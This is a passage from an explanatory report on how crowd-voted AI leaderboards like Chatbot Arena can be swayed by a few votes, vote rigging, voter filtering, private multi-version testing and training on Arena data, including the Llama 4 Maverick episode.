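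Discarding old votes would affect some models more than others, however. A model added in October would keep all its votes, while one removed in February would lose all its votes and drop off the board. A gentler option is to give old votes less weight. If the weight halves every six months, a vote from a year ago counts a quarter as much as one from today. But if all of a model's votes are old, giving them less weight doesn't make them more relevant to what people ask now.

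Arena applied its window only to Fable. That was enough to deal with a change in Fable itself, but its opponents' scores still depended on votes from before July.

#### A ranking for each prompt

*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* takes the idea of categories much further by estimating a ranking for each individual prompt. Since a single prompt rarely has enough votes for this, the researchers use past votes to train a language model that reads a prompt and predicts a Bradley-Terry coefficient for every AI model on it:

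P(A beats B on prompt x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A(x) − β_B(x))))

Each β now depends on the prompt. For example, the program might learn to rate A 60 points above B on a request for a poem and 30 points below B on a request to fix code.

An operator can then choose a fixed list of prompts, predict the results on each and combine them into one ranking. New votes would still improve the predictions, but what the ranking measures would no longer change automatically when visitors ask different questions. The predictions can also guide a router, which sends each prompt to the model most likely to answer it well. The researchers' router reached first place on Chatbot Arena in January 2025, which suggests that the predictions capture real differences between prompts.

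They are still predictions, though. If a model retired before people began asking a certain kind of question, the program has to estimate its performance on those questions from its results on other kinds. A prompt-specific ranking is also hard to check, since the prompt may have only one vote or none. Frauen and colleagues got far too narrow margins from uncorrected predictions, which is a reason not to trust such estimates too readily.

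#### Old models as anchors

An operator could also keep a few old models on the site permanently, so that new models meet them directly on current prompts instead of being compared with them only through a long chain of opponents. LMSYS did this briefly in 2023, when it brought back an early GPT-4 to check its score.

Anchors would also help detect a change in the mix. If two models are unchanged but one starts to beat the other more often, the prompts or the voters must have changed. Detecting a 20-point shift in the gap between two closely matched anchors would take about 4,700 direct comparisons in each period. A site as large as Arena could collect that many, but most commissioned studies could not.

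Keeping old models in the pool as anchors would sometimes give visitors worse answers, and developers eventually shut down their old commercial models. Open-weight models make better anchors because an operator can keep running the same files indefinitely. In the 2025 audit, however, open-weight models were more likely to have been retired than proprietary ones.

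## How few votes can move a rank, and how bad votes are filtered

In one set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two is enough to change which model comes first. Nobody has suggested that those two votes were dishonest. More votes and more cautious ranks help when a rank depends on a few honest votes, while logins and filters help with the separate problem of dishonest voters.

### Finding the votes that matter most

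With only two models, the calculation is easy. If A beats B by 510 votes to 490, removing 21 of A's wins puts B ahead. With 64 models, each vote can affect every score, and there are far too many possible sets of votes to try them all.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, use an approximation instead. They estimate how much the scores would change if the operator removed each vote on its own. If we treat the opponents' scores as fixed, removing one vote changes a model's score by about

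173.7 × (p − y) / I

where p is the predicted chance that the model wins, y is 1 if it won and 0 if it lost, and I is the sum of p(1 − p) over all its votes. Suppose a model has 1,800 votes, about the average in this dataset, and I is 360. Removing a loss that it had a 90% chance of winning raises its score by 0.43 points. Removing a win that it had a 90% chance of getting lowers its score by only 0.05. Surprising results therefore matter most.

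To test A's lead over B, the method removes the votes that support the lead most and fits all the scores again. Refitting shows whether the order changes, so the method can't report a change that doesn't happen. It can miss cases, because several votes may have a large effect together even though none stands out alone. The smallest number of votes that would change the order may therefore be lower than the number reported. Checking about 50,000 votes took under three minutes on a personal computer.

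### How few votes were enough

The table shows how many removals changed the leader on five leaderboards. The last column uses ranks based on margins of error, which allow several models to tie for first. It counts the removals that added a model to the tied group or took one out.

| Leaderboard | Votes | Removals that changed the leader | Share of votes | Removals that changed the group tied for first |
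|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 29 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% | 125 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 160 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 25 |
| MT-bench, rated by experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% | 92 |

The top two models on Chatbot Arena were both preview versions of GPT-4. The two votes were losses by the runner-up to much weaker models, Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. One voter had asked how to package Python code, and the other wanted C++ projects for a student's CV. When the researchers showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, it preferred GPT-4's answer each time. Most people would probably have agreed with GPT-5.1, but that doesn't make the votes invalid, because a model that should win 90% of its comparisons should still lose one in ten.

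Lower ranks can be just as sensitive. Removing a single vote changed which models were in Chatbot Arena's top ten, and removing a different vote changed which were in the top 20. Rankings outside AI can be sensitive too. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA basketball games changed the top team in a Bradley-Terry ranking.

#### Public votes and expert ratings

MT-bench was much less sensitive than the public leaderboards. It has 80 prepared questions, and its 58 raters were mostly graduate students. Huang and colleagues suggest that the expert raters and carefully designed questions explain its lower sensitivity.

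Their other results suggest that the gap between the leading models matters at least as much. When they removed every vote involving Chatbot Arena's second-placed model, changing the leader took 38 further removals instead of two. When they also removed the votes involving the models in third to fifth place, it took 63. The remaining votes still came from the public, but the leader no longer had such close rivals. MT-bench has only six models, so its top ranks are less crowded.

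MT-bench was also less sensitive when AI judges replaced the people. Changing its leader then required removing 40 of 2,400 judgements, compared with 9 of 49,938 for AI judgements of Chatbot Arena conversations. MT-bench's expert raters can't explain that difference, since AI judged both sets, but its questions might.

### Why a narrow margin of error doesn't rule this out

Two votes could change the leader on Chatbot Arena only because the top two models had almost equal scores. A model with 1,800 votes has a margin of error of about 18 points, and removing two surprising losses moves its score by less than one point. A reader who treated the top two as tied would therefore lose little information.

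On a larger leaderboard, however, a lead can be well outside the margin of error and still depend on a small share of the votes. Suppose A wins 505,000 of a million votes against B. A leads by 3.5 rating points with a margin of error of 0.7, so the lead is very unlikely to be luck. But removing 10,001 of A's wins, about 1% of the votes, would put B ahead.

The margin allows only for chance variation in the votes, whereas the removal test takes out the votes whose loss would hurt the leader most. Removing 10,000 votes at random would take about 5,050 from A and 4,950 from B, and A would still lead comfortably. Huang and colleagues also found that random removal did less damage than targeted removal in real data. In each of 100 trials per dataset, they removed a random 1% of the votes. Chatbot Arena's leader stayed first in 77 trials, and the leader of every other dataset stayed first in all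 100.

The share of votes needed to change a rank also tends to fall as a leaderboard collects more votes. With two models and 1,000 votes, a lead must be about 62 votes, or 6%, to fall outside the 95% margin. With a million votes, a lead of 1,960, or 0.2%, is enough. A low percentage on a large leaderboard therefore isn't proof of a poor ranking. It should worry an operator mainly if one unusual group, such as a few very active voters, could have supplied the decisive votes. The usual margins would not reveal this because they are calculated as if votes were independent.

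### Removing, adding and flipping votes

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, released in May 2026, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi extend the method to adding votes and reversing their results. They looked for the fewest changes that would put a different model first, up to 5% of each dataset:

| Leaderboard | Removals | Reversals | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|
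| Chatbot Arena | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Vision Arena | 50 | 25 | None found |
| WebDev Arena | 179 | 12 | None found |
| MT-bench, rated by experts | 92 | 46 | None found |

Reversing a vote takes a win from one model and gives it to the other, so it often has about twice the effect of removing the vote. The count of 179 removals for WebDev Arena therefore looks far too high next to the 12 reversals needed there, and Huang and colleagues had already found that 18 removals were enough. On Chatbot Arena, they needed only two removals, compared with the other team's five. Both teams checked their results by refitting, so the gap between their counts probably comes from how they searched for influential votes. Any such count is best treated as an upper limit on the number of votes needed.

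In one version of the test, nine added comparisons still changed Chatbot Arena's leader, even though the stronger model won every one, as the existing scores predicted. Choosing which models met was enough on its own to change who led.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter test that required the lower model to move far enough ahead that the two models' margins of error no longer overlapped. This took about 13 times as many changes on average. For example, it took 19 removals instead of two for the models in 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena.

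The ranking as a whole was much more stable than individual places. Thirty reversals, chosen to disturb the full order of Chatbot Arena's 64 models as much as possible, changed the order of only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs. The researchers suggest that operators use the method to detect when a few votes decide a rank, so that they can delay the update or collect more comparisons between the models concerned.

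### What dishonest votes could do

These tests rely on choosing votes after seeing all the results, while a dishonest voter can only add new votes to whatever comparisons the site offers. Fleisig and colleagues simulated this on their set of just over 100,000 Arena votes. Directed votes, meaning votes cast to help a chosen model, could raise it two to three places when they equalled less than 2% of the total. At about 10%, the largest gain was 20 places. As with added copies, models just below a cluster of close rivals were the easiest to move.

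The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the dataset's size. On that basis, the text board, which has 9.24 million votes, would require about 185,000, or 2%. Fleisig and colleagues expect their results to apply most directly to smaller boards, such as those for code and search.

An earlier paper, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), found in a simulation with 1.7 million votes that much smaller shares could be enough. Moving one of the top five models by one place took between 163 and 3,125 directed votes, at most 0.2% of the total. All of these votes were on comparisons that included the model being moved, whereas many of the votes in the later study were not.

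The share of all votes can therefore be a misleading measure of risk. A model's score depends mainly on its own comparisons, so the scores of new models, which have few, are easier to change. If a new model has won half of 3,000 comparisons with equally strong opponents, 100 extra wins would raise its score by about 11 points. That could move it up several places near the top of a crowded board. But the score's margin of error would already be about 12 points, so a careful reader would not have relied on the model's exact rank.

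Both studies used saved votes. Fleisig and colleagues' main results assume that voters can tell which models they are judging. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not manipulate the live leaderboard. Their simulated votes therefore didn't have to pass the site's bot detection, limits or filters, some of which the operators keep secret or change over time. The simulations show that directed votes could move a rank if they were counted, but they don't show how many would be counted. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate its leaderboard.

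### Making dishonest votes expensive

Chatbot Arena's developers worked on defences with the researchers who ran the 2025 simulation. The site already had bot detection, rate limits and a check for malicious users, and it was adding logins and another bot check. None of these can stop someone who pays many real people to vote, but they can make manipulation more expensive.

Rate limits work partly because most comparisons don't include the model a dishonest voter wants to help, so the voter has to submit many more prompts than votes. In the simulation, moving a model from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes but 206,000 prompts. At 50 prompts per account, that would require 4,120 accounts. New identities are easy to create without logins, but harder if every account needs a phone number or an established social media profile.

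Usage limits and login rules also burden honest visitors. The researchers suggest basing the limit on the behaviour of ordinary users, for example at the median, but that would restrict about half of them. If people have to log in, they may also stay away or ask different questions, which can change a ranking even if the login rule never blocks a dishonest vote.

### Detecting odd voters

Logins also let an operator examine all of a person's votes together. Chiang and colleagues proposed a test for this in 2024, using internet addresses to identify voters. For each vote, the test takes the share of earlier votes on the same pair that were at least as favourable to a given one of the two models. If a voter picks that model when only 10% of earlier voters did, the share is about 0.1. The test then combines the shares from all the person's votes:

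M = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_j)

Each share of 0.1 adds 4.6 to M. One such vote means little, but ten bring M to 46, which is above the threshold of about 35 at which the test flags a voter with ten votes. The test checks each voter at five random points within their first 100 votes, so that nobody can plan around the checks. *SciArena* (2025), which presents a voting site for answers based on scientific papers, uses the same test.

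Chiang and colleagues tried the test on 25 people who had entered obviously strange prompts, such as "hi" a hundred times, and 25 ordinary voters. At the stricter of two settings, it caught 13 of the strange voters and wrongly flagged one ordinary voter. If careless voters are rare, a test with these error rates can flag more honest people than careless ones. Suppose 100 of a site's 10,000 voters are careless. The test would catch 52 of them and also flag 396 honest voters. One error in 25 is too little evidence for a reliable false-alarm rate, but even a rate of 1% would flag 99 honest voters.

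A stricter threshold avoids most false alarms but misses more bad voters. *3D Arena* (2025) describes a public site for comparing computer-generated 3D objects, where voters log in through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The site flags voters who disagree with the majority so often that it would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 cases. It flagged 31 of 8,096 accounts, when chance alone should produce almost none. But if ordinary voters agree with the majority 70% of the time, someone voting at random would need to cast roughly 100 votes before the test was likely to flag them.

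#### Arena's filters

On 17 September 2025, Arena began removing votes from users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns". It described these users as people who vote arbitrarily, but did not announce what test it uses or how many votes it removes.

In January 2026, Arena began applying its filters for leaked model names and poor-quality data more consistently to all votes, and started removing duplicate votes from its text-to-image and video boards. It reported that ranks barely changed, but warned that scores could move more on boards with few votes. This is reassuring, but many of the filters were already running, so the comparison doesn't measure their total effect. Arena could show this by publishing its rankings with and without each filter, as it does for ties and style control.

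Filters for duplicates and leaked names are less likely to exclude people with minority preferences, because they don't depend on which answer the voter chose. They can still change the mix of prompts, since people who ask common questions lose more votes. A filter for odd voting patterns is riskier because it depends on voters' preferences.

### Attention checks for paid raters

An organiser who hires raters can test their attention directly by including a few comparisons in which one answer is clearly wrong, such as an answer about a different topic. The error has to be obvious to anyone who reads both answers. If the "right" answer is merely the one most people prefer, the check penalises attentive raters with unusual taste.

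Several checks work much better than one. With two options, someone clicking at random passes a single check half the time. If raters must get at least eight of ten right, a random clicker passes 5% of the time, while an attentive rater who gets one check in 20 wrong passes 99% of the time. Adding ten checks to 100 real comparisons raises the cost by about 10% if each check takes as long as a real comparison.

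Screening raters made a large difference in the image-compression study described earlier. That screening tested their eyesight and displays rather than their attention, so attention checks may help less. Attention checks also don't show that a rater knows enough to judge a legal contract or a piece of code.

### When honest voters look like bad ones

Zhao, Rush and Goyal explain in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) that careless votes are hard to remove because a random choice between two answers often looks the same as a sincere choice based on personal taste. When Chiang and colleagues had experts check the facts in 160 comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models, the experts agreed with the public votes 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. A test that compares each vote with the consensus would therefore count many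 careful votes against the people who cast them.

Careless votes can change the ranking. Zhao and colleagues found that replacing 10% of votes with random ones could move two models by up to five places. But random votes don't favour any particular model, and on average they pull every win rate towards 50%. A 100-point gap would shrink to about 90 points, so mainly models that were already close would change places.

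Removing an honest minority can be worse. Suppose 80% of voters prefer A to B 55% of the time, and the other 20% prefer B 80% of the time. B wins 52% of all votes and leads by 14 rating points. If a filter removes half of the minority as anomalous, A wins 51% of the remaining votes and leads by 8. Collecting more votes would not correct this, because the filter would keep removing the same kind of voter. Statistical models that estimate each rater's reliability from how often they agree with others have a similar weakness.

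Filtering individual votes can also distort the scores. Min, Pang and colleagues, in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), suggest discarding any win by a model that was very unlikely to win based on past scores. But if A leads B by 400 points, B should still win about one comparison in 11 when all votes are honest. A filter that discards wins with less than a 10% chance would remove all of B's wins, making A look unbeatable against B. It might also remove losses like the two that decided first place in the Chatbot Arena data, so the filter could change the leader. Min and colleagues conclude that fully protecting the leaderboard is difficult.

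An operator can reduce the risk of filtering out people with unusual taste by comparing each voter's choices with their own earlier ones instead of with the majority's. The operator shows a voter the same two answers again a week later, with the sides swapped. Someone with unusual taste should usually make the same choice, while a random clicker will change it half the time. This requires repeat visitors and uses up votes that could have gone to new comparisons. It also doesn't catch dishonest voters, who can stay consistent by favouring the same model every time.

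## Testing several versions in private and publishing the best

A developer can get a score that is too high even if every vote is honest. Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names and see the results privately. If a developer tests ten versions and releases the highest scorer, its score will be too high on average, even if all ten versions are identical.

To see why, suppose luck is equally likely to make each score 10 points too high or 10 points too low. A single version's score is then right on average. With two identical versions, the higher score is too low only if both were unlucky, which happens one time in four. Otherwise it is 10 points too high, so on average it is 5 points too high.

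Real errors are closer to a bell curve. The table assumes that each score has a standard error of 10 points, which gives a margin of error of about 20 points and takes roughly 1,200 votes against equally strong opponents:

| Identical versions tested | Average error of the highest score | Chance that the true strength is below the published range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 2 | +6 | 5% |
| 10 | +15 | 22% |
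| 27 | +20 | 50% |
| 50 | +22 | 72% |

The published margin doesn't reflect this, because it is calculated as if the released version were the only one. A developer gets the same "lottery ticket" effect by entering copies of a model on a public board, although readers can at least count the copies there.

### Luck and real differences

Developers don't usually test identical versions. As Singh and colleagues describe, a developer near the end of a project often has several candidates that each do better on different tasks. The version with the highest score is then likely to be both luckier and truly better than the others. Its average lead over a typical version is

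lead = c × √(spread² + error²)

where spread is the standard deviation of the versions' true strengths, error is the standard error of each score, and c depends on the number of versions (1.54 for ten and 2.25 for 50). The share of the lead that is real is spread² / (spread² + error²).

Suppose a developer tests ten versions, and the standard deviations of their true strength and of the measurement error are both 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 22 points above the average version's true strength. About 11 of those points are a real improvement that users will get, and the other 11 are luck.

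Votes cast after the release remove the luck, because the developer can no longer choose among them. How quickly this happens depends on whether the operator keeps the old votes. If the operator pools old and new votes, the luck shrinks in proportion to the old votes' share of the total. For the best of ten identical versions with 1,200 test votes each:

| Votes after release | Luck left in the pooled score |
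|---|---|
| 0 | 15 points |
| 1,200 | 8 points |
| 3,600 | 4 points |
| 10,800 | 1.5 points |

The operator can remove the luck from the score at once by discarding the test votes, but the model then starts again with no votes. If the operator keeps the test votes and soon stops showing the model, much of the luck stays in the score permanently.

### How many versions developers tested

To find out how common private testing was, Singh and colleagues collected comparisons in early 2025 and asked each anonymous model who had made it. On the main board they counted 27 private models from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, as well as ten from Google and seven from Amazon. Another 16 from Meta appeared only on the vision board. They found none from academic labs.

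These counts are approximate. The team had only one reply from a few of Meta's versions, and models can be wrong about who made them. Some of Arena's own experimental systems, for example, identified themselves as ChatGPT. The team also couldn't see private models' scores or tell how much the 27 versions differed. Meta's total was probably unusually high because the study covered the weeks before a major launch.

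But private testing was certainly widespread. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*, published around the site's second anniversary in 2025, reports more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models. Singh and colleagues also point to a week in November 2024 when Google took first place with one experimental Gemini model, lost it to OpenAI six days later, and regained it the next day with another. They argue that Google could hardly have done this without testing several versions in parallel.

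#### Was the policy secret, and was it fair?

Singh and colleagues called this an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied that it had published its rules for unreleased models on 1 March 2024. In April 2024, a year before the audit, the software developer and AI blogger Willison (2024) quoted the rule allowing anonymous tests, which supports part of LMArena's reply.

But the passage Willison quoted doesn't mention testing several versions of the same model. In its reply to the audit, LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every provider could do so. The rules therefore disclosed that models could be tested anonymously, but they seem not to have said explicitly that a provider could test several versions, which is the permission that matters most for the selection effect. A small lab could have read the rules and still not realised that it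 could enter ten versions.

On fairness, LMArena said that any provider could submit as many versions as the site could handle, and that large labs submit more because they develop more. It had helped Cohere evaluate nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues say Cohere had never tested privately before their experiments, so its total for those months doesn't show what a typical small developer knew or did.

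Even if every developer is allowed to test privately, some can test far more than others. According to The Decoder, LMArena said that it tries to satisfy all testing requests "within our capacity". When requests exceed that capacity, Arena has to choose which versions to test, and it now earns its income from the developers who want them tested.

### Two tests with Cohere's models

Singh and colleagues couldn't see Meta's private scores, so they ran their own tests on Arena in March 2025. They first submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names, without telling Arena that the two were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

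LMArena objected that the team had left out the margins of error LMArena had given them. It listed the scores as 1069±27 and 1054, the second with a margin of 18 points on one side and 22 on the other. The ranges overlap widely, so the results gave no evidence that the two entries differed in strength.

The margins do overlap, but that would be a good objection only if Singh and colleagues had claimed that one copy was better. They knew the two entries were equally strong because both were the same model. With margins this wide, two identical entries will differ by about 14 points on average, so a gap of 15 or 17 is ordinary luck. A developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from that luck.

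The second test used two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Both were serious candidates for release, and each was slightly better on different benchmarks. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. With a 38-point gap, the higher version should win about 55% of their meetings. If the margins of error were similar to those in the first test, the gap would be slightly too large to put down to chance, so at least some of it was probably real. But Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as the extremes of what they observed, so the gap may be larger than usual.

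### How large the effect is

The two sides' estimates for identical versions are closer than their dispute suggests. LMArena simulated 50 identical submissions with 3,000 votes each and found a gain of about 11 points, while Singh and colleagues calculate 17.7 for the same case. Their formula replaces c with √(2 ln N), where N is the number of versions. For 50 versions, this gives 2.80, but the exact value of c is 2.25, which would lower their estimate to 14 points. Ties may explain most of the remaining difference, because they make scores steadier. If 30% of votes were ties, the gain would be about 12 points.

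This 11-point bias could easily move a model four or five places among the closely packed leaders on Arena's text board, though LMArena's technical note on the simulation, *Feedback on Figure 7*, calls it "tiny". The note also assumes at least 3,000 votes per version. According to LMArena's reply, it had been listing models tested before release once they had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. Arena's current policy sets the minimum at 1,000. With 1,000 votes per version, the bias would rise to about 19 points. But few developers are likely to test 50 versions, and new votes would steadily reduce the effect of luck.

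The main dispute is over a much larger number in the May 2025 version of the audit, where Singh and colleagues write that testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points in a simulation. In its appendix, they say the same graph shows a gain of 50 points for 20 versions. These can't both be right, because testing more versions should increase the gain. The 100-point gain would require a spread of about 65 points between versions, and the 50-point gain about 27. The abstract of their later conference version gives neither gain.

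Whichever figure is right, the simulation can't show how much luck inflates a score. The researchers drew each version's true score from a bell curve and picked the highest, so by their own description the gain came entirely from real differences between versions. LMArena pointed out that the size of the gain depended on the width they chose for the curve, and that they didn't derive that width from Arena's data.

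Their appendix also includes a fuller calculation, with 50 versions, a spread of 20 points and 3,000 votes for each version. They put the gain at about 56 points and call it bias. With the exact value of c, the gain is 47 points, of which about 43 are real and would remain if the released model were scored on fresh votes. Only the other 4 are luck.

LMArena has the better argument about accuracy. It wrote in its note that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". Someone choosing a model benefits if its developer released the strongest version it tested.

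But private testing may still be unfair. In another of the audit's simulations, a developer whose models are weaker on average overtakes a stronger rival because it can test several and publish the best, while the rival enters only one. The winning model may well be better than the rival's single entry, but its rank is a less reliable guide to the two developers' abilities than it seems, since the rival might have had an even better candidate that it never tested.

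Also, the version that is best at winning Arena votes may not be the best in other respects. If two candidates know the same facts but one agrees with users more readily, private testing may lead the developer to release the more agreeable one. Collecting more votes would not remove its advantage, because new voters would have the same preference.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta announced that an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena, according to the launch text quoted by Willison (2025). *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that this score put it in second place. The Maverick that Meta released for download was a different version.

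LMArena then added the downloadable version to the site, where it ranked 32nd by 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). It came below older models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The Decoder cautions that many models on the board were only slightly apart, so a fall of 30 places may exaggerate the difference in quality.

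Meta had partly disclosed the difference by using the word "experimental". In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of the policy didn't match what LMArena expected from developers. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and said it was updating its rules. From then on, it scored only the unmodified version.

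Choosing the best of many versions may have added some luck to the first score. If 27 identical versions had each received 3,000 votes, luck alone would have raised the highest score by about 13 points on average. The larger problem was that voters had judged an experimental version that differed from the one users could download. More votes would have measured the experimental version's strength more precisely, but users would have learned nothing more about the version available to them.

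### Training on Arena data

Private tests also give developers data. When Cohere went from one version on the site to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%, according to Singh and colleagues. Those prompts can help a developer prepare for later ones, because many recur. Between November 2024 and April 2025, about a fifth of the prompts that Arena sent to Cohere's models in an average month were duplicates or close paraphrases.

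The prompts on Arena also differ from what people ask elsewhere. Singh and colleagues cite an analysis of 33,000 Arena conversations, which included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. Training a model for this mixture might improve its Arena score without making it much better for a business that uses it for other work.

To estimate how much such training could help, they took a model with 7 billion parameters and trained three copies in the same way, changing only the share of the training examples that came from Arena. They tested the copies on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena. An AI judge, GPT-4o, compared each copy's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

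| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, the 112% gain reported in the audit's abstract. Nearly three-quarters of the improvement came with the first 30%. Singh and colleagues think a large developer could gain more because it would have more data and could tune the mixture, which they did not do.

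LMArena replied that this is not evidence about Chatbot Arena, because Arena-Hard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes. Singh and colleagues chose it because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Chatbot Arena's. That makes it reasonable to use for comparing ordinary models, but the correlation may not hold for models trained on the same kind of prompts. The training might have given the copies a style that GPT-4o rates more highly than people do. It would probably have some effect on human votes, but it would be a mistake to expect a rise of 26 percentage points.

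The flat MMLU scores are weaker evidence of overfitting than they look. Overfitting here means learning the peculiarities of Arena's prompts instead of becoming more useful in general, and training on conversations could make a model more useful without improving its answers to multiple-choice questions. A more convincing test would have people compare the three copies on conversations from outside Arena. If the Arena-trained copies won there too, the data would have made them better assistants.

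### Today's rules

Arena still lets developers test several versions in private, "subject to our system's constraints". It shows each version under its own code name until the score settles or the developer withdraws it. Arena then shares the results with the developer and takes the version off the site. Once Arena starts testing a public model, however, the developer can't withdraw it from the test, and Arena publishes the score at the end.

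The main change since the audit is the "preliminary" tag, which Arena introduced on 18 September 2025 for models that developers had tested anonymously before release. The tag covers more models than the "provisional" mark LMArena proposed in its reply to the audit, which would have applied only if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. But LMArena would have removed that mark after 2,000 new votes, while the current policy requires only "enough" votes.

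The policy also doesn't specify whether Arena drops the test votes when it removes the tag. If it keeps them, some of the luck will remain. For a model with 3,000 test votes, 2,000 fresh ones would reduce an 11-point bias only to about 7 points.

Other rules deal with the problem behind the Maverick case. A model must normally be available to the public before Arena lists it. A developer can get a score up to two weeks early by opening the model to direct chat on Arena, but must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The policy of 30 April 2026 also let a developer choose a system prompt (standing instructions that shape a model's answers) for a public model's test, but Arena has since removed the sentence allowing this.

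Of the audit's five recommendations, Arena has clearly adopted one:

| Recommendation | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Not adopted. Private results go only to the developer, who can withdraw a version. |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Not adopted. The only stated limit is Arena's capacity. |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Not adopted. The policy has no such quota. |
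| Choose pairs by the 2024 adaptive rule | At most partly adopted. Public models have a "typically uniform" chance of appearing, with adjustments. |
| List all retired models | Adopted. Arena keeps a public list. |

Arena has also become less specific about what it will publish. In mid-2025, LMArena promised in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July, so that others could reproduce the leaderboard. In the current policy, it promises only "a fraction of the data".

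Publishing every private score would let readers estimate the selection effect, but it would also reveal how companies' unfinished models were doing, and some companies might stop testing. Arena could instead score each released model only on votes cast after its release. The number of private versions would then no longer bias the score, though developers who tested more of them would still have a wider choice of models and more of Arena's data. Arena took a similar step in July 2026, when it dropped Claude Fable 5's June votes from four of its boards.
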